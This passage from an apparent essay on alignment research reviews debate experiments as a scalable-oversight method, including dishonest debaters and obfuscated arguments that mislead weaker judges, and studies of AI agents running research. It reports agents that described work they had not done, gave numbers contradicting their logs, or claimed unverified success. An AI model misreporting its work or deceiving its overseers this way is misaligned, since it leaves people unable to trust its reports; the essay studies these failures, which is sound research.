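Counting primes illustrates the idea. There are 25 primes up to 100, but suppose Alice says 26. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 26, so at least one is false. If she correctly says 15 for the lower half but says 11 for the upper half, which has only 10, Bob challenges the upper half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after at most seven splits in total they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A range of a billion numbers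 would take at most 30 splits. The method works because Bob can count the primes himself, so he always knows which half to challenge.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits. A classifier that saw six pixels of each picture was right 59.4% of the time, and 88.9% of the time when two competing agents chose the pixels. The agents could see the whole picture and the classifier could not, a difference that also mattered in later experiments.

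### Two experiments without a benefit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a collection based mostly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The researchers hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotations.

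The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers, too little time to read the whole story. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with the quotations from both sides, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

On the roughly half of questions with the most tempting wrong answers, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone. Adding the quotations raised this to 73.3%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 71.7%. Adding the arguments to the quotations also lowered accuracy in the other two groups of questions, by 2.8 and 4.6 percentage points.

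The team suggested that the arguments may have failed because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a survey also said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them. The short time limit was a less likely cause, because judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds in a pilot. The researchers did not regard their result as strong evidence against debate in general.

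*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, also from 2022, tested the main explanation a few months later. Ten professional writers added rebuttals to the earlier arguments. The judges this time were the best 16 of 32 candidates. They had up to five minutes for each decision and could decline to answer.

Judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% when they had the story and quotations. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. When the researchers rewarded judges for declining unless they were at least 75% sure, the ratio of right to wrong answers was 4.9 both with and without the arguments. None of these differences was significant. The team concluded that debate is not a helpful format for reading comprehension, but might still help with highly technical tasks.

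Poorly written arguments do not seem to explain the result. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments at over 7 out of 10 on average, and rated those for correct answers higher than those for wrong ones. But the second experiment reused the stories, questions and arguments of the first, so the two together are only a little more evidence than one failure would be.

### Experiments in which debate helped

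In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) kept the QuALITY questions but did not let the judges read the stories. The judges saw only what the debaters wrote and the passages they quoted, which the software confirmed as genuine. The 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges could ask questions and continue the debate for as many rounds as they liked.

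The team compared debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is a pessimistic model of current training, in which a system learns to please a person who can't check its claims. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). The debates were also about a third shorter.

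Each judge also received a score,

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave the correct answer, and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who finishes 90% sure of the correct answer after continuing twice scores about −0.25, while one who flips a coin at the start scores −1. Being 95% sure of the wrong answer costs more than four points. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. So by this measure, debate was only slightly better than flipping a coin, because judges were sometimes very confident and wrong, while consultancy was worse.

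When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and was bad at lying. In consultancies, judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%). By contrast, human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

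The comparison had a practical weakness because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June, and the participants changed over that period. The team reran parts of the analysis to allow for this. Some participants were also members of the research team.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a benefit from debate between language models. The researchers also hid the stories from the judges and used a tool that marked each quotation as verified or unverified. To get persuasive speeches, they had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each and selected the one a model rated most convincing.

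| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were. As debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. Judges became less accurate with more persuasive consultants. These results support the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than defending it, at least when both sides can quote from the story. When human judges made mistakes in debates, the most common cause was a weak argument for the correct answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

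Samuel Bowman worked on both of the 2022 experiments and on both of these, so at least one researcher treated the null results as a reason to change the experiment rather than leave the direction.

### Which change made the difference

The experiments differed in several ways. The table gives the judges' accuracy. For the single-turn experiment, it covers only the questions with the most tempting wrong answers.

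| Experiment | Debaters | Rounds | Could the judge see the story? | With debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, single turn | Professional writers | 1 | Yes, for 90 seconds | 71.7% | 73.3% with both sides' quotations |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Professional writers | 2 | Yes, for up to 5 minutes | 72.2% | 74.8% with both sides' quotations |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | 2.7 on average | Quotations only | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
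| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 3.8 on average | Quotations only | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | 3 | Quotations only | 88% | 78% with consultancy |

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from the 2022 results: the debates could continue indefinitely, judges could ask questions, and judges could not see the story. Later evidence counts against the first two. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was no more accurate as a judge after six rounds than after one or two, and that a weaker judge became less accurate. They also found that human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters.

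Quotations clearly matter, since Khan and colleagues' model judge became less accurate when they removed the quotations and more accurate when they removed the arguments and left only the quotations. This matches the single-turn experiment, in which quotations helped and arguments added nothing. But the judges in 2022 also had genuine quotations, so introducing verified quotations can't explain why debate failed then and succeeded later.

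There is more evidence for debater skill as an explanation. When Khan and colleagues deliberately made debaters more skilled, judges became more accurate. Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern, with judges 84% accurate when the debaters were people and 78% when they were GPT-4, but the difference was not statistically significant. Skill doesn't easily explain the 2022 results, however, because professional writers made the arguments and the arguments were good.

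The remaining two differences, access to the story and the comparison condition, probably explain most of the gap in results. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments could still search the story and read quotations chosen by both sides, so they already had much of what a debate provides. In the later experiments, judges without a debate had either one expert who might be lying or no help at all. GPT-4-Turbo reached 92.5% when given the full text, so judges who can read the whole story don't need a debate.

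None of these experiments repeated the 2022 design while changing only the judge's access, so this explanation rests on comparing different studies. If it is right, the later work did not overturn the null results, because debate helped only the judges who could not look things up.

The two-turn experiment also shows how easily researchers can blame the wrong auxiliary assumption. The team reasonably guessed that debate had failed because the debaters didn't rebut each other, so they ran a second experiment with rebuttals. In every later study that varied the number of rounds, rebuttals seemed to make little difference.

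### Tasks on which the judge has all the information

Future AI systems may know facts that their supervisors don't, and they may also reason better about facts that both know. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Three were like the story questions, with an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5 models, and the judges were models of equal or lesser ability.

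Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether debate also beats a judge answering the question alone.

Where the judge could not read the article, debate passed this test with every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. It still did worse than giving the judge the article. On text questions with no hidden information, the results depended on the judge:

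- Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5, which was as capable as the debaters, did worse.

There was no significant difference on questions with images either. Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most relevant judges, because both models were weaker than the debaters but could follow the arguments. The benefit was small or absent for these two.

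The researchers suggested that their test might be unfair to debate because the judges had much more practice at the baseline method, answering questions directly. Developers train models to do that and seldom train them to judge debates. Training the judges to evaluate debates first would test this explanation.

The result was more encouraging in a variation that included only cases in which the consultant, or one of the two debaters, argued for the answer the model itself preferred, which is closer to ordinary use. In consultancy, judges were about equally likely to believe the model whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were much better at noticing when it was wrong, though they also rejected some correct answers. Noticing mistakes matters for training, because rewarding a model's mistakes teaches it to repeat them.

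### Training models to debate

None of these experiments used debaters trained to win debates, although the 2018 proposal was about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B to debate the story questions against copies of itself. Training favoured the speeches that most increased the judge's confidence in the speaker's side. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo adjusted so that its stated confidence matched its accuracy.

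Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, although neither model had learned from the correct answers during this stage. Training a consultant to be persuasive brought no such improvement. The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words as before, while the consultant mostly repeated itself and learned tricks that worked on this judge but less well on another.

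The group also compared debate with forms of consultancy that gave the judge progressively more of what a debate offers.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points came from hearing both sides and comparing them directly. Only two came from debate itself, in which each side can answer the other, and part of that gain may come from better training rather than the replies. Single-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, were judged just as accurately. The overall result is positive, but it counts against Irving and colleagues' expectation that refutation would be a main reason debate works.

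### The newest experiment

The most recent experiment on debate as a source of training rewards had more favourable results, on tasks with no hidden information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

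They measured the judge by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read transcripts to see how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge's checking without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
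| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points, which the team considers the more reliable figure. In the three successful pairs, the critic mostly helped the judge recognise wrong solutions, for instance by supplying an input on which a program fails.

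Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two. This explanation is more useful than a general verdict on debate because a developer can measure both conditions before relying on the method.

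With only five pairs, the explanation remains a hypothesis. Whenever one condition failed, so did the other, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. It also can't fully separate the effect of the conditions from that of general ability, because the successful pairs were also the most capable.

Rebuttals again made no measurable difference. A single independent criticism produced nearly all of the gain, so the full debate may be unnecessary for labelling answers. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still help in training, which they did not test.

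The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the original proposal, because the critic could say what it thought and nobody had trained it to mislead the judge. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's opinion were about as accurate as the critic itself. That is good if the critic is honest, but judges who follow a critic so closely may also follow a deceptive one.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. When participants were unsure of the answer, models persuaded them of true and false claims equally well. Each participant talked with only one model, so the setup resembles consultancy more than debate. The results strengthen the case for adding an opponent, but they also show that judges can't be relied on to notice falsehoods on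 their own.

Michael and colleagues left open whether debate works on judges with strong prior opinions or cognitive biases. Almost no judge had an opinion beforehand about the answers to the story questions, so those questions did not test this. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies the issue using speeches that vary the style of argument but keep the evidence and conclusion fixed.

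### The obfuscated-arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported testing debate with people, mainly on physics questions with surprising answers. They fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both sides might know that the conclusion was false without being able to say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this problem, which better debaters might make worse.

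*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer in a short computation, but that writing the computation out in steps a person could check would make it far too long. Researchers therefore want debaters to split the problem into parts, then split one of those parts, and so on until the judge can check what remains. Someone has to choose which part to examine at each stage, which is impossible when the argument is obfuscated.

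Suppose a dishonest debater claims that 91 is prime. An honest opponent can show that this is false without finding a factor. If 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 64. The dishonest debater then offers a proof in four parts: 91 is not divisible by 2 or 3, by 4 or 5, by 6 or 7, or by 8 or 9. The opponent tries each number, finds that 7 divides 91, and challenges the third part.

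Instead of 91, the debaters could argue about a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can run the remainder test quickly, so both debaters know that the number isn't prime. But no publicly known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which.

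If the judge can examine only one range, the honest debater has to guess which claim is false and will pick it once in 1,000 debates, so the dishonest debater wins the other 999. In this case the judge could also run the remainder test, but would have no such shortcut for many other questions.

A judge who requires debaters to locate an error rewards obfuscated arguments, whose errors are hard to find. But if the judge accepts the bare claim that there is an error somewhere, a dishonest debater can defeat any long, correct argument by making that claim.

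The PSPACE result does not rule this out, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the factor. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addressed part of the difficulty. In the 2018 framework, an honest debater might need an exponential number of steps to simulate the AI system under discussion. The new rules let the honest side win with a number of steps that grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. But debates that break a problem into parts remained vulnerable to obfuscation.

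The experiments with people and language models provide little evidence about how serious the problem is. Michael and colleagues did not find it significant in their debates, but in those debates a debater who knows the story can often expose a lie with one quotation. They also point out that their debates included evidence and let the judge ask questions, while Barnes and Christiano were looking for the limits of the method. Arnesen and colleagues likewise accept that stronger models might find ways to confuse the judge.

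### Prover-estimator debate

The three researchers who developed doubly-efficient debate proposed a response in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks the problem into smaller claims. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. Both receive rewards along the way, and the estimator does well by giving accurate probabilities.

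In the example with 1,000 ranges, the estimator knows that one claim is false but not which, so it gives each a probability of 99.9%. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the factor is can't profit from challenging these estimates, because any claim it picks is true 99.9% of the time. But the whole argument needs all 1,000 claims to be true. If the judge treats the estimates as independent, the probability of that is

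0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The prover has therefore not proved that the number is prime, although nobody has found the error. If the prover repeats the trick one level down, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of parts (one in a million for 1,000 parts).

The proof relies on the prover's limited computing power. The estimator's probabilities don't have to match the truth exactly, as long as the prover has no efficient way to tell the difference. A dishonest prover can make an argument whose flaw is hard to find, but if the prover can't find the flaw either, it can't show that the estimates are wrong.

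The guarantee has a price for honest provers. Suppose that all 1,000 claims are true, but the estimator gives each a probability of 99.5%. Each estimate is wrong by only half a percentage point, so the prover gains little by challenging one of them. Yet the probability of the whole argument falls to

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

A correct argument would then look almost certainly false. The researchers exclude such cases with a stability assumption, which requires that small errors in the estimates do not greatly change the conclusion. This rules out an argument that fails if any one step fails, but allows one that needs only 900 of the 1,000 claims to be true, because an estimate of 99.5% for each claim still makes the conclusion nearly certain.

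The theorem doesn't establish how many important questions have stable arguments. Arguments that draw on many independent sources of evidence are often stable, but long mathematical proofs usually aren't, and neither are arguments that a large program has no security flaws. In such cases, an honest AI system might have to find a different argument that is stable, and there may be none. The protocol therefore protects the judge from some false conclusions but doesn't ensure that the judge can learn every true one.

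No one has proved that training would lead real models to play this way, either. The theorem covers what the best strategies achieve, but a model might never discover them. The judge must also be right about the smallest claims, so the questions about bias and persuasion still apply. Elasky and colleagues mention a proposed safety case for debate (a structured argument that a system is safe), which also depends on assumptions about whether training converges and explores enough strategies.

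Researchers could test the central part of this directly by training a prover on problems where they know the answer but have made the flaw hard to find, then measuring whether the estimator's probabilities keep the judge from accepting false conclusions. They would also need to include true arguments of similar length, because otherwise a protocol that rejected every long argument would pass the test.

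## Experiments run and judged by AI agents

AI agents can now propose a method, write the code, run the experiment and report the result. AlphaEvolve's search through about 2,500 probe designs was one example. When a failed experiment takes a few dollars instead of weeks of a researcher's time, teams can collect many more negative results and retest old ideas. But each result then also depends on the auxiliary assumption that the agent ran the experiment competently and described it accurately.

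### Alignment failures with a measurable target

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a study at Anthropic in which AI agents worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, described a new training method, and applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agent tried again.

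The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

c = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero, while one that closes 20% on all three scores 20%. This metric discourages methods that fit a single test, but it also records some partly successful methods as complete failures.

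For all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. However, the version on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reports that the trained models scored lower on instruction following in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of these drops was statistically significant, but the check could only detect drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points, so this is weak evidence that there was no loss. Ten drops out of ten would be unlikely by chance, so the training probably weakened instruction following.

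For comparison, the team collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the problems, no human idea both preserved the model's other abilities and scored above zero, but those were untuned first attempts, so their failure is weak evidence against the underlying ideas.

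The agents also cost less than a researcher, at about $4 an hour each in model fees compared with $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

In 30 further runs, agents started from one of the human researchers' proposals and did about as well as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. This doesn't show that the proposals were worthless, because the agents could drop an idea after what the instructions called "a fair, well-diagnosed try". In a related experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods.

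The agents often converged on one approach. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Hundreds of failures from such a search may share one cause, so a team can't count them as separate evidence against the whole direction. Chen and colleagues showed how misleading such a count could be by restricting the methods agents could use against sycophancy.

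| What the agents could use | Largest share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, also on data they built themselves | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training the model to match a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

The agents in the second row tried more methods than any other group and did worst. A team that saw only their results might have concluded that training hardly reduces sycophancy, when the real obstacle was the restriction. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference between the first two rows means little.

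These failures were well characterized and had measurable targets. Chen and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended work such as scalable oversight, where no benchmark can show conclusively whether a method succeeded. One benchmark was not enough even for these failures. Agents that optimised a single test of prompt injection closed 70.9% of the gap on that test, but widened it by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% on a third.

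A search of this kind can also succeed despite false negatives, because it needs only one good method and later attempts can find one even if an agent wrongly rejects another. But a team deciding whether to abandon a direction relies on the negative results, so they need to be correct.

### Questions without a score to improve

A month earlier, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had given the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two research questions that had no benchmark to optimise. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and GPU time to write a paper, which an author of the original paper then reviewed.

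One question was how to detect distribution shift in data given to a model that makes predictions from tables. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The agent mistook the failure of a few methods for the failure of the whole direction. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap", compared it to proof by example, and scored the paper 1 out of 6.

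The other question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It dropped its main hypothesis after one early null finding, then spent more compute confirming a negative finding on other models. The reviewer, David Africa, gave this paper 2 out of 6 and noted that each time the agent rejected an idea, its next one was narrower and duller.

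Both agents regularly had other AI systems review their drafts. These systems found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results in the final papers. The agents abandoned attractive claims when the data contradicted them, and one caught a statistical error that had seemed to reverse its negative finding. Their conclusions were still unreliable because the agents generalised too far from small or artificial datasets.

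Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had made no progress. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. When they repeated the first question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent made most of the same mistakes, though it found and used a real dataset with a distribution shift.

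Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., October 2026) tested nine agents, including ones running GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5, on 15 open problems in fields such as physics and chemistry. About half were exploratory, such as finding where a method stops working. The scientists who proposed the problems listed conditions that a good paper had to meet, and none of the agents' 135 papers met them all.

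In that test, 114 papers failed an integrity check, usually because they described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. This looks worse than what Kirgis and colleagues found, partly because a paper failed if it broke any one of the rules. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. The newest models may report their work more honestly, but GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers, which may have helped its score.

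### False negatives from faulty code

A bug can make an agent reject a good idea even when the goal is easy to measure. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) describes 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The models found similar ideas but differed mainly in how well they tested them. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one trial or treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea.

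In one case, Grok 4.5 twice discarded row normalization, which rescales each row of a matrix to a standard size, because of its own scaling bugs. If the code gets the overall size wrong, training steps can be far too large or too small, which makes the result worse whether or not the normalization is useful. The second failure added no evidence against the idea because it was also caused by a bug.

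*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents for research, describes a similar error. An agent's experiment ran out of memory, and the agent concluded that its method "doesn't scale". The code had been storing a large matrix unnecessarily, and once the agent fixed this, the method significantly outperformed the baseline.

Kimi K3 handled a failure better in the Prime Intellect runs. It tried SOAP, an existing procedure for updating a network's weights, and got a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.309 for its usual method. It then tested the SOAP code on a small problem with a known solution. After 400 steps, plain gradient descent had an error of 0.0076 and SOAP had an error of 0.789, so the code was probably faulty. The agent found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the gradient and corrected the calculation. The loss on the language model then fell to 3.571,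 which was still worse than the usual method, so the agent rejected SOAP. The second result is much better evidence against SOAP than the first, though it applies only to that training setup.

### Checking an agent's negative result

A failed experiment is weaker evidence against an idea when a bug could have caused the failure. In the earlier example with mature tools, a workable idea failed 20% of the time, and one failure lowered the estimated probability that the idea was workable from 0.5 to 0.17. Now suppose there is also a 40% chance of a bug that makes every idea fail. A workable idea then fails with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and one failure lowers the estimate only to about 0.34. If a check reduces the chance of a bug to 5%, the estimate becomes about 0.19. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why a quick check for bugs can be worth more than another quick experiment.

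The most direct check is a known-positive control, in which the agent runs the same procedure on a case where an effect is known to exist. Kimi K3's small problem served this purpose. A researcher could also plant a detectable property in a model's activations before accepting an agent's report that probes found nothing. The planted effect should be about as large as the effect the team hopes to find, since a crude experiment may detect only much larger effects.

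The control should also cover how the agent plans experiments and interprets results, not just the code. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai et al., 2026) gave agents questions from published papers but withheld the experimental design and findings. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long prompt. The known answer is that accuracy is highest when the information is at the beginning or end and lowest when it is in the middle. Even the best agent scored below 50 out of 100 for recovering the published findings without adding wrong ones, and most errors came from planning the experiment or interpreting its results. These agents used models such as GPT-5, so current agents may do better.

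An independent reimplementation can catch faults that a control misses. A second agent, preferably running a different model, writes the experiment from a description of the idea without seeing the first agent's code. In the example above, if the two implementations' faults were entirely independent, a second failure would lower the estimate from 0.34 to about 0.22, while rerunning the same code would leave it nearly unchanged. But isolating agents can make the search for a working method less efficient. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading each other's results, the best score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1% in a single run. A team may therefore want to let agents share results while they search for a method, but keep them apart when they check a failure.

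The third check is to compare the report with the code and logs. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents on 100 research tasks, found that the code differed from the described method in 72.1% of the analyses. If the agent never ran the method it describes, its negative result applies to a different method. A reader can't detect this mismatch from the report alone, but an agent with access to the files can check for it. Chen and colleagues required a written description before each training run and had a second model reject code that did not match it.

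Such a comparison has to be compulsory. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent guided only by its prompt that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified success closed only when the system itself blocked unverified claims. The survey also warns that automated reviewers tend to favour papers written by language models and penalise critical statements, so a favourable AI review can't replace the comparison.

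A log review should also establish which part of the experiment failed. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats a run without any measurements as a coding failure and repairs the code first. For other failures, it proposes three to five explanations, and a separate critic rates the evidence for each. A fixed rule then determines whether to refine the method, redesign the experiment or drop the hypothesis. The system obtained usable measurements on 11 of 12 topics, compared with five when the model wrote a single reflection on what went wrong. This shows that more experiments ran properly, but not that the system correctly diagnosed the ideas that failed.

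Even a correct negative result can become outdated when the rest of the setup changes. In the Prime Intellect runs, a setting that had not helped earlier produced a new record when Claude Opus 5 retried it under a new training recipe. Claude Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made training worse separately but better together. *The Life of a Negative Result*, an essay on these runs and the open-ended case studies, proposes recording the configuration behind each failure and retesting the idea automatically when that configuration changes. An alignment team could record the model, data and metric so that an agent can repeat the experiment when a better model appears.

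## How researchers decide whether to stop

An AI agent can retest a rejected idea for a few dollars, but most research directions still take people months or years, and someone has to decide whether to fund another year of work. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether any rule can guide this decision. Alignment researchers have written some rules for it, but often rely on judgement.

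### Philosophers' rules for giving up

Because of the Duhem problem, scientists can always save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption. Lakatos therefore proposed judging a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. Each programme has a hard core that its supporters agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Lakatos imagined Newtonians who predict an unseen planet, as astronomers did before discovering Neptune, but cannot find it even after building a bigger telescope. Rather than blame the law of gravitation, they propose that a cloud of dust hides the planet and send a satellite to detect the cloud.

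Lakatos allowed researchers to revise a programme after failures if it remained progressive, meaning that each new version predicts something the last one did not and some of these predictions prove correct. A programme is degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures afterwards. By this standard, von Klinski and colleagues' repair of lie detectors was progressive, because the new probe also worked on characters absent from its training data. A developer who patches a defence after each successful attack has a degenerating programme, unless the patches also stop attacks that nobody has tried yet.

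Researchers who judge a series can distinguish a revision from a wholesale rejection, an advantage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* traces to Thomas Kuhn. But reaching a verdict can take decades. In 1881 the physicist Albert Michelson tried to detect the ether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, by measuring the "wind" it should produce as the Earth moves through it. He found no wind and announced that he had refuted the theory of a stationary ether. Lakatos's essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* recounts what happened next. Hendrik Lorentz showed that Michelson had miscalculated and that the theory predicted only half the effect he had looked for. Michelson and Edward Morley repeated the experiment in 1887 and again found nothing, but Lorentz reconciled the result with the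 theory by proposing that objects change their dimensions as they move through the ether. After another experiment in 1897, Michelson decided that he had drawn the wrong conclusion ten years earlier. Physicists came to regard the 1887 experiment as a great negative result only about 25 years after it, when Einstein's rival programme had explained it and correctly predicted much else.

Feyerabend objected in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standard gives no practical advice without a time limit, because a programme that seems to be degenerating may be about to recover. Adding a limit does not help, since anyone allowed to wait can ask, "why not wait a little longer?"

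Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival has overtaken it, but must not deny its poor record. Lakatos added that such people would mostly have to work in private, because journals should refuse to publish them and foundations should refuse to fund them. Stubborn researchers can therefore continue, but funders still face Feyerabend's question of when to stop paying, and Lakatos conceded that answering it takes common sense.

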